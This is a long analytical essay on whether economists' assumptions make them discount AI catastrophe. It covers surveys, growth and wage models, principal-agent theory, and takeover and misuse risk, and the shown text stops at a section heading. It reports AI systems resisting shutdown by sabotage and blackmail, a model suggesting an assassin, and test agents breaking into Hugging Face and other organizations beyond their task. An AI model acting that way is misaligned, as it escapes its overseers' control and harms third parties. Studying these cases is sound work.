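# Economists' assumptions and the risk of AI catastrophe

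## Three questions about AI that economists often answer together

Economists have studied artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of growth and a threat to jobs. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some have also had to say publicly whether they think AI could kill people on a vast scale or take control of the future from humans. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity), contrast "techno-optimists", who expect an explosion of wealth, with "AI doomers", who expect machines to take over. They also describe a group in between, often economists, who think both camps exaggerate hugely.

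One explanation for that middle position is a disciplinary prior, the default expectation that people trained in a field hold before they examine the evidence on a particular case. An epidemiologist who hears of a new virus expects cases to multiply until something stops them, while an economist who hears of a new machine expects firms to adopt it slowly, prices to adjust and workers to move to other jobs. Such a default is reasonable because it draws on many past cases, but it fails when the new case lacks whatever made the old ones turn out as they did. James Pethokoukis, a policy writer, gives an example in *AI anxiety*, his early-2026 reply to a viral essay about the speed of AI progress. He writes that economies adjust by gradual reorganization and not by sudden collapse or instant takeoff, and "that should be your baseline scenario". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that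 an economist's training actively misleads people about AI, but it would take surveys to establish whether economists discount the danger more than others do.

### Terms

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for AI systems of very different power. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do, without supervision, the range of work that capable human adults do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over a hundred experts, instead defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so it need not be able to do physical work such as plumbing.

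Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Growiec and Prettner quote a 2016 definition like this by Holden Karnofsky, but in their own models they set a stricter condition, that machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Transformative AI need not be AGI, since a collection of narrower systems might transform a great deal. An AGI might also cost so much to run that it transforms nothing for years.

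Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, such as a web browser or a program it writes. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flight is cheapest, while an agent can also book it. This difference also matters for danger. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in 2023 that language models could hardly destroy humanity when they could only talk to people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, he calls it "a big miss" not to have seen that computer code is also a language, and that a system that writes and runs code can do much more than talk.

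An AI catastrophe is human extinction, mass death or permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems or by people using them. Neither a recession nor mass unemployment by itself qualifies.

### Routes to catastrophe

The best-known route is takeover by misaligned systems, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. A capable agent with almost any open-ended goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, which makes people who might switch it off an obstacle. Growiec and Prettner point out that this requires neither consciousness nor hostility, only a conflict over things like energy and computing power. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely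 such an outcome is.

A person or group could use AI to cause mass casualties that they lack the skill to cause alone, even if the AI itself does not rebel. Engineered pathogens cause the most concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one OpenAI model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, although they add that difficulties with equipment, materials and practical execution may still stop a novice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 expert statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety warning that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

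A third possibility is that people lose control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve human wants partly because they cannot run without human work. If cheaper machines replace that work through a series of individually sensible decisions, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People's loss of influence could then become irreversible even if no AI system ever revolts. Within the literature on AI risk, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes two such accounts and their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

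### What each question turns on

Economists who discuss AI are usually answering one or more of three questions. How fast will AI raise output? What will it do to wages? Could it cause a catastrophe?

Output could grow at very different rates. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. Growiec and Prettner think that after full automation, growth could climb towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year, which would double the economy in roughly three years. Which figure is nearer the truth depends on how easily machines can replace other inputs, on bottlenecks (tasks that nobody can speed up or replace), and on how research produces new ideas. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws these considerations from the standard growth model of AI by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

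Bengio and colleagues attribute much of economists' disagreement about wages to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. Evidence up to late 2025 could not settle either question. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

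Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on other factors. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list what AI systems can do, whether they have a propensity to use those abilities harmfully, and what access people give them. For misuse, the user's intentions replace the system's propensities.

All three answers depend partly on AI's capability, which is a good reason to consider the questions together. Someone who believes that AI will stall near its present level can reasonably give a small answer to each. But the doubts economists are best equipped to raise are mostly about adoption, consumer demand, regulation and scarce complementary inputs, rather than capability. These factors limit how much output a given AI system adds to an economy. Economists would need a further argument to show that they also limit what the same system can do for one malicious user, or when acting on its own.

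### Why one answer does not settle another

Economic growth, whether slow or fast, is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A pathogen can kill millions in a year of 2% growth. Whoever makes it needs a capable AI system and access to a laboratory, but doesn't need firms to have reorganized around AI, so Pethokoukis's observation that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI is little comfort. The deaths might well reduce output afterwards, but by then it is too late for growth figures to serve as a warning. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, full automation can lead to abundance if the AI shares human aims, and to extinction if it does not, either at the moment of takeover or years later.

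Growth and wages come apart by arithmetic. If *Y* is output, *s* the share of output that goes to workers and *L* the number of workers, then the average wage is

*w* = *sY* / *L*.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share in the United States at around 60%. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200, the number of workers stays the same, and labour's share falls to 20%. Total pay then drops from 60 to 40, so the average worker earns a third less even though output has doubled. Such a fall is not guaranteed, but a forecast of *Y* alone cannot rule it out.

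Smith describes a possible catastrophe that would not require wages to fall first. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it before long. If that software stopped working, for instance because of a malicious update, people would begin to go hungry within weeks, and there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. He does not rank this high among his fears, since he expects that people could use a rival AI to fix the damage. Wages could also fall almost to nothing while people lived comfortably on dividends or public transfers. Whether that counted as a catastrophe would depend on whether they still had a say in how their society was run.

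The three questions are still somewhat related. Gradual loss of control would happen through the labour market, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Growth is also linked to danger, because AI that speeds up AI research would raise output and capability at once. An answer about growth or wages can therefore be evidence about catastrophe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the catastrophe would come about.

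### The commentators

Eight people appear repeatedly in the public argument, and they do not belong to a single school of thought. Three are based at George Mason University in Virginia. Tyler Cowen directs the free-market Mercatus Center there and co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution. Alex Tabarrok co-writes the blog and an economics textbook with him. Robin Hanson has written about the economics of machine minds for decades. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023) reproduces passages from a Hanson essay of the same title, in which he attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change.

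Cowen's views on AI are more mixed than his reputation suggests. In an interview that a Stanford literary blog picked up under the heading *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world. Yet Cowen (2023) expects upheaval on the scale of the printing press, recommends "radical agnosticism" about where it leads, and supports technical work on keeping AI aligned with human aims, some of which he has funded. He also does not assume that the tools of economics will last. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, reports that the final chapter of his latest monograph explains why marginalism, the analysis of choices in small increments on which modern economics rests, will dwindle.

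Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, has changed his mind about the risk from AI. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), published that December, he was "not very afraid" that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity. By mid-February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he had concluded that humanity had mostly lost control of its destiny. Days later he explained that his pet rabbit's illness had contributed to that post's gloom, but that he had nonetheless become much more worried about catastrophe, above all about terrorists using AI to design viruses. He still thought an army of robots was a remote prospect.

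Pethokoukis writes on policy, in the newsletter Faster, Please! and elsewhere, and is not an economist. He draws on economists for his case, including Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford University. He borrows Jones's image of an economy as a set of pipes in which the narrowest determines the flow. Jones has also modelled the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of human extinction.

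Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a Nobel laureate, is known in this debate for his low estimate of how much AI will add to output. He was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and with Todd Lensman he has shown that slow adoption of a powerful technology can be the best policy when its harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia focuses more on wages. With Donghyun Suh, he has described paths to AGI on which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. Jones and Acemoglu are the clearest examples of economists who expect bottlenecks or modest growth and still think serious harm is worth modeling.

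### A test for each assumption

A reader can test any assumption that economists bring to AI by asking what it means, where it has held, what it depends on, and which of the three questions it helps answer. For example, in one of his lesser arguments, Pethokoukis follows the economist Dietrich Vollrath in saying that people who become more productive choose to work less, so output rises by less than productivity does. This has held in rich countries, where people have taken part of their gains as shorter weeks and earlier retirement. But it depends on output being tied to the hours people choose to work, which becomes less true as machines do more of the work unaided. The argument is relevant to growth and, to some extent, pay, but it gives no reason to expect fewer engineered pathogens or better-behaved machines.

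## Do economists discount AI catastrophe more than other people?

Nobody has shown that they do. People who call economists complacent about AI usually point to a few well-known writers, who may not be typical of the profession. Surveys are better evidence, but nearly all surveys of economists cover growth and jobs rather than catastrophe.

### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed of these surveys in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

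Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on AI. The team also invited famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two are in the sample. About 3% of all invited experts finished the survey, and someone willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts is probably more interested in AI than the average economist.

Respondents first forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop, then again under different assumptions about what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows the average probability each group gave that scenario and the group's median forecasts of annual growth. As in Karger and colleagues' analysis, "AI experts" includes both the company staff and the policy researchers.

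| Group (number surveyed) | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth 2025–2029 | Same years, if AI progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | Same years, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (52) | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public (401) | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

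The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year for the rest of this decade, so economists' forecasts for that period were no more conservative than those of people who work on AI. The groups clearly differed only when they forecast growth two decades ahead and assumed rapid AI progress. In that case, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year, while a quarter of the economists expected at least 4.5%. Karger and colleagues still found more disagreement within the groups than between them. They also suspect that displaying past growth rates prominently in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards historical averages.

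Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain how AI could improve so much but growth so little. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, adds that several economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

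The famous economists missing from that sample do answer regular polls by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago. In *AI and Growth*, the Center asked panels in the United States and Europe whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. It did not ask about catastrophe. Weighted by respondents' confidence, the American answers were 46% agree, 47% uncertain and 8% disagree, and the European answers were 44%, 50% and 6%. Daron Acemoglu was among the few who disagreed, arguing that the applications needed for substantial growth do not exist yet and that complex organizations will take time to adopt them. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth.

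### Why growth forecasts cannot stand in for views on extinction

Suppose an economist's forecast for 2025–2029 matches her profession's medians, with growth of 2.5%, a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 4%. She then comes to believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone in that period. If her forecast follows a bell curve and she counts extinction as the worst possible growth outcome, her median falls only to about 2.4% and her 10th percentile to about 0.6%. Anyone reading her survey answers would probably conclude that she had become slightly more worried about a recession.

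Some of the economists had catastrophe in mind. One wrote that under rapid progress humanity could lose control of AI or of global stability, and that war or the misuse of bioweapons might then destroy most of civilization and reduce growth to zero. A low growth forecast can therefore come from someone who is very worried about AI, but the low forecasts usually didn't. Karger and colleagues found that respondents with low forecasts mentioned such dangers less often than those with high ones.

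No known survey reports economists' own estimates of the risk of extinction. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts that includes economists. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progressed slowly. The institute published no separate figure for the economists. They made up 54 of the 231 experts in the panel's February round, so the overall median is weak evidence of their views.

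Even with such a figure, the answer would depend on whom the economists were compared with. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard discussion of the subject nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, probably in large part because people who attend such events are already worried.

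Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. An economist who put the risk from AI at 3% would be in line with Metaculus users, somewhat below the median AI researcher, and far below the Harvard audience. Prominent AI experts' estimates vary even more, from zero (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

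### How many economists study transformative AI

The number of economists working on transformative AI is another possible sign of a gap. In April 2026, a physicist who had been corresponding with several economists claimed that probably fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously at all. He blamed much of this on Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by having more workers and machines.

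The claim about numbers is wrong. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of the new work in American economics, has a volume on transformative AI, and in 2025 it issued a research agenda for the field by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. With Charles Jones, Christopher Tonetti, Pascual Restrepo, Basil Halperin, Philip Trammell, Ioana Marinescu, Donghyun Suh, Growiec and Prettner, that makes at least twelve people, not counting Acemoglu. The physicist's essay discusses about half of them. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the economists, or about 17 people, gave the rapid scenario a probability of at least 20%.

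His explanation is doubtful too. One economist replied that his colleagues had been dismissing AI's effects on jobs well before Acemoglu's paper appeared. Another reader thought the paper was a symptom, not a cause, of economists' lack of interest, and still considered the economics of transformative AI a niche topic.

The charge is more plausible if "taking it seriously" means treating extinction as a possible outcome, because far fewer economists have written about that. But at least one central bank has published something on it. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas described three scenarios for the economy: growth slightly faster than today, AI making intellectual work so abundant that the economy becomes almost unrecognizable, and human extinction. This shows that economists at an official institution were willing to consider extinction in print, although including it as a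 scenario does not make it likely.

A defender of the profession cited those scenarios to argue that economists write little about extinction because they have little to add. Economics studies how people allocate scarce resources, and scarcity would no longer exist if everyone were dead. That may explain some of the silence, but economists can still study the decisions people make beforehand, such as how much risk to accept for faster growth. Jones, Growiec and Prettner have all studied that tradeoff.

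### Three explanations for a gap

If a proper survey found that economists worry less about AI catastrophe than other people do, their training might be the reason. Or people who distrust dramatic predictions might be more likely to become economists. Economists might also just share the doubt, common throughout universities, about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Steven Byrnes favours the first explanation, at least for some economists. He thinks they learn that certain things do not happen in real economies, notice that AGI would make those things happen, and conclude that AGI is an incoherent idea, when they should instead conclude that AGI would be an exception.

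Two economists who replied to him agreed that this description fits their colleagues. One, a professor who calls himself a doomer, said that other economists tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people control. The other noted that for 200 years economists have rightly told a sceptical public that machines lead to better jobs. He thinks their pride in having been right makes it harder for them to recognize an exception.

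Other readers preferred the third explanation. One pointed out that most academics in any field doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, and that economists' suspicion of grandiose claims usually makes them more accurate. Byrnes replied that timing is not the real disagreement. People readily plan for the climate of 2100, he argued, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within fifty years would already be preoccupied with it. But he conceded that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken, because specialists tend to picture AGI as a version of what they already study. If so, training in economics may prepare people to think about AGI no worse than training in any other field.

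Some people may also discount the danger because they have never come across the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Economists have even less professional reason to know these concepts.

### Evidence that could separate them

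The most direct test would be to ask new students of economics, history and chemistry about AI catastrophe before their first lecture and again at graduation. If economics training causes the scepticism, economics students should start out like the others and then diverge. If sceptical people choose economics, economics students should already differ on the first day. If academia in general causes it, students in all three subjects should become more sceptical compared with people of the same age who did not go to university. Some universities restrict the economics major to students above a certain grade, which would allow a cleaner comparison between those who just qualified and those who just missed the cutoff.

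An easier test is to ask people how likely catastrophe would be if superintelligence already existed. If economists doubt only that it will arrive, they should give about the same answer as everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume rapid progress, so it could come close to this test by publishing the panel's 2026 answers by profession.

Such a comparison already exists for growth. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of the institute's panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, against 15% for the median computer scientist. Assuming that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, and the median computer scientist expected 5.5%. So the economists expected a given level of AI to change the economy less,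 though they were no more sceptical about AI progress.

The economists in the main survey also disagreed with one another mostly about what AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how far AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual forecasters' uncertainty about their own predictions. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about the AI and hardly at all about the economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems, which would make some disagreements about AI look like disagreements about economics.

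This evidence counts somewhat against the third explanation, at least for growth, but it does not establish the first. Superforecasters on the same panel expected less growth than the economists did under rapid progress, only 3.4% in the late 2040s. These forecasters are chosen for the accuracy of their past predictions, regardless of what they studied, and in the main survey their leading reason for expecting modest growth was the historical trend. Starting from past averages may therefore be enough to produce a growth forecast like an economist's, even without training in economics.

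## AI as capital, as a tool and as an agent

Besides a respect for past averages, economists learn a habit of sorting whatever goes into production into labour and capital. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the durable equipment they do it with, such as lathes, lorries and office buildings. A standard formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, relates the two to output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

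Here *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* productivity, while α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output depends on capital. If α is one third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. With no workers, output is zero however many machines there are. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which counts computing hardware as capital, explains that, up to now, capital has produced nothing without labour to use it.

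The two words also have associations that the formula leaves out. A worker chooses whether to take a job, wants something in return and can learn a different trade. A lathe belongs to somebody, does nothing until a person starts it, and has no aims. An economist who classifies AI as capital may come to think of it as being like the lathe, although *K* is only a quantity.

### The case for calling AI capital

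Firms buy or rent AI, and its owners can sell it or switch it off. It also depreciates. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the same progress that makes it easier for AI to replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete.

Models of earlier automation have been a reasonable guide to AI so far. Growiec and Prettner note that economists have often modelled AI as they modelled industrial robots, as machines that take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. Radiology fits this pattern. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 software was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. But real cases vary, and someone has to be legally liable for mistakes, so hospitals still employ radiologists, whose wages have reached record highs.

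Economists who treat AI as capital can still forecast large economic changes. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work using computing power. In his model, the economy eventually automates every task essential to growth. After that, a shortage of workers no longer causes diminishing returns to additional computing power.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for a handbook on transformative AI, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some defective machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from the good ones. In every stable outcome, the defective machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. The result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but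 it shows that economists can model a catastrophe without assuming that machines want anything.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that economics teaches four habits of thought that fail for AGI. Economists separate labour from capital, expect markets to reach equilibrium, and treat gross domestic product as a measure of how much the world has changed. They also focus on trade, even though a sufficiently powerful AI might do better by killing people and taking their property.

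Byrnes's complaint about labour and capital concerns AGI that could found companies, do research and learn new skills, using remotely operated robots for physical work. He acknowledged that the AI of August 2025 was nowhere near this. He argues that economists would call such a system capital because it is not made of flesh and blood, though it would resemble labour in most other respects. Somebody has to decide where to put an injection-moulding machine and what to make with it, whereas an AGI, like a capable new employee, could look around and find something useful to do. Byrnes thinks that anyone who has seen a film about robots will ask what the machines want and who would win a fight. He fears that economists stop asking these questions once they class AGI as capital, because nobody asks them about an injection-moulding machine.

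Some readers replied that economists already have a better category, human capital, which covers people's knowledge and skills. But human capital stays with the person who has it. A surgeon can't quickly pass her skill on to a thousand colleagues, while the owner of an AI surgeon could copy the system onto any suitable hardware.

Another reader gave a stronger reply, arguing that economists ignore the possibility of AGIs staging coups because they do not expect AI to have the ability or inclination, rather than because they mistake it for an ordinary machine. Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticizes, has written that AI is partly an increase in labour supply, partly in capital and partly in productivity. His scepticism about catastrophe can hardly come from treating AI only as capital.

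Byrnes is probably right that the word "capital" discourages some questions. But moving AI from capital (*K*) to labor (*L*) would not answer them, because a production function does not include what workers want either. An economist who counted AGIs as extra workers would forecast more output, but still could not calculate whether the AGIs might seize control.

### Growiec's hardware and software

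In *Hardware and Software* (2024), Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and his co-authors Jabłońska and Parteka divide production into the two things it always requires, a physical action and instructions for carrying it out. They call the person or machine that performs the action "hardware" and the person or program that supplies the instructions "software".

| | Supplied by people | Supplied by machines |
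|---|---|---|
| Hardware (physical action) | Physical labour | Machinery, including computers |
| Software (instructions) | Thinking and deciding | Computer programs, including AI |

If *X* is the total amount of hardware and *S* the total amount of software, then

Output = *F*(*X*, *S*), with *F*(0, *S*) = *F*(*X*, 0) = 0.

So production always needs some of each, but machines can replace people within each row of the table. A taxi, for example, needs something to move it and something to steer it. The engine took over the moving long ago, and a self-driving program can take over the steering.

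The usual model of capital and labour is a special case, in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. That was roughly true of industrial economies, where workers were indispensable because only they could supply the instructions. Growiec and colleagues therefore distinguish mechanization, in which machines replace physical labour, from automation, in which programs replace human thinking. Large-scale mechanization began around 1800 and automation around 1980. They call it "false comfort" to conclude from the Industrial Revolution that new jobs always appear. People who lost physical work then could move to mental work, so we can't infer from their experience what happens when machines take over mental work too.

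Growiec and colleagues found that machines provided a growing share of both hardware and software in the United States from 1968 to 2019, but that accumulating human capital contributed most to growth. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec adds that human thought and computer programs still complement each other overall, because people have to do some of the necessary thinking. He expects this complementarity to end only with transformative AI.

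Growiec's division is useful for thinking about catastrophe because it separates machines that carry out decisions from machines that make them, but it doesn't specify whose purposes those decisions serve. Growiec thinks future growth will most likely not benefit humanity, but that conclusion depends on arguments about the goals of AI systems, which *F*(*X*, *S*) does not include.

### Property, tools and control

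Someone who calls AI a tool might mean that it is legally property, that it behaves like a tool, or that it will stay under its owner's control. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A guard dog is property, but it acts on its own and sometimes bites the wrong person. The trading programs that Hadfield and Koh mention in connection with the 2010 "Flash Crash" were both property and tools, but they probably worsened a fall that none of their owners had ordered and that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

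AI is property today, but the law could change. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign liability for the actions of AI agents that sign contracts and spend money. One way is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and employers are usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave, or appeared to give, an employee. An instruction as general as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear. The other way is to treat an AI agent as a legal person, like a corporation, which people could sue. The agent, though still property itself, would then need assets of its own for a court to seize.

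Legal ownership gives the owner rights against other people, but her control over the system depends on whether she can notice what it is doing and correct it. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to weaken that ability, because a firm that waits for human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Supervisors may also lose their skills. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library than those who coded by hand. The quiz covered material they had used minutes earlier, so it is weak evidence about skills built up over years, but it tested the kind of understanding needed to check an AI's code.

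### Delegates with aims of their own

Economists have long studied delegates who do not share their employer's aims. In principal-agent theory, the principal is the person who wants something done and the agent is whoever does it. Suppose a shop owner employs a salesman whose effort she can't observe. Working hard raises his chance of making a sale from 20% to 60%, but he dislikes it as much as he would dislike losing $100. If she pays him a bonus *b* for a sale, hard work earns him 0.4*b* more on average. He will therefore work hard only if

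0.4*b* ≥ 100,

which means a bonus of at least $250. She doesn't have to trust him or know much about his character, as long as he wants the money.

A bonus can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The salesman might earn it by pushing goods on customers who will return them next week, and no contract can list every such trick. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the problem of AI alignment. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some behaviour, but no reward can cover every situation, so even a system that is good at pursuing goals may not be pursuing the intended ones. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code. When a user then told the model about trouble with their spouse, it suggested hiring an assassin.

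AI should be easier to manage than people in one respect. Most people dislike work, so much of principal-agent theory is about stopping them from shirking. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build AI agents with no inclination to shirk. Designers can shape an AI's preferences, though imperfectly, in ways that no employer can shape a worker's.

The usual remedies are harder to apply to AI. The shop owner's bonus works because the salesman values money for reasons that have nothing to do with her. The reward in AI training is more like an upbringing than a wage. The training program uses it as a signal to adjust the system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and it gives the system nothing to spend or lose.

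Threats of dismissal have a similar problem, because they deter only an agent that cares about keeping its job, and an AI that cared about this would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and others in which a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Reputation might work better, since trading partners could refuse to deal with an AI agent that had cheated before, but this would require records that the agent couldn't erase or fake.

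Principal-agent theory gives economists a good reason to expect AI systems to depart from their instructions, but it does not predict how much damage would follow. A dishonest salesman costs the shop some money, but he can't do much worse, partly because he is one man and partly because the owner can call the police.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. They had been taking a test of their cybersecurity skills, and attacking Hugging Face was not part of the test.

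One could read this as an accident with a tool. The agents were being tested on hacking, and OpenAI had not isolated them well enough to confine the hacking to the test. Systems trained to score well on such tests might attack whatever they can reach without any wish for independence. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organizations during tests, which it attributed to misconfiguration of the tests. If such flaws fully explain the incidents, developers need to build better test environments.

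But poor isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they went there. A saw without a guard can injure whoever touches it, but it doesn't go anywhere by itself. The agents may have taken a step nobody had asked for because it seemed useful for their assigned task. Principal-agent theory covers a similar pattern in people, such as a salesman who earns his bonus in a way the shop owner never intended.

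OpenAI owned the agents throughout but took a week after the attack to work out that they were responsible. The incident is strong evidence against assuming that AI does only what its owner directs, or that ownership guarantees control. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because breaking into one company during a test is far less serious than seizing power, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew.

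The previous autumn, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a broader claim in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He rejected the view that AI is "just a machine, and machines are things we master", and called it "a real and mysterious creature". The incident supports his doubt that we master AI, but one can share that doubt without thinking of AI as a creature.

### Why Noah Smith became more worried

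Noah Smith's change of mind in February 2026 began when the tool assumption failed in a different way. He had treated language models as chatbots, but then saw coding agents carry out whole projects. He cited Spotify's co-chief executive as saying that the company's best developers no longer wrote code themselves.

In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Shapira soon afterwards, he said he now expects AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie and only later into a god. He uses "genie" to mean a system with enormous abilities and no stable aims of its own, which does whatever its user wishes. He considers it more dangerous than a god because he sees little reason for a superintelligence to kill people, while some people certainly would. In the scenario he fears most, an angry teenager uses AI agents with no working safeguards to obtain a set of lethal viruses.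 Civilization collapses even though the AI acts as a tool and stays under its user's control.

Smith previously put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the risk of civilizational collapse at perhaps 1%. He now puts the chance of either at roughly 10%. The new figure is weak evidence of the actual risk, because he based it partly on the answers of chatbots that he argued up from 1.5% to 10%, and partly on a survey in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and 10%. His reason for raising the estimate is more persuasive than the number, since it depends only on agents becoming more capable and some people wanting to do harm.

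He also told Shapira that he finds it reassuring when AI agents go off track. He suggested that a disobedient agent might refuse a terrible order, like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and that small failures alert society before a large one happens. The Hugging Face attack did serve as a warning, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The attack offers less support for the comparison with Petrov, because he held back, while OpenAI's agents disobeyed by launching an attack that nobody had ordered.

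## Equilibrium and the expectation of steady growth

Steven Byrnes's second complaint about economics is that it teaches people to expect markets to settle down, which he thinks the market for AGI could not do. Economists do tend to expect steadiness, but "equilibrium" has several meanings, and only some of them relate to slow growth.

### Three meanings of equilibrium

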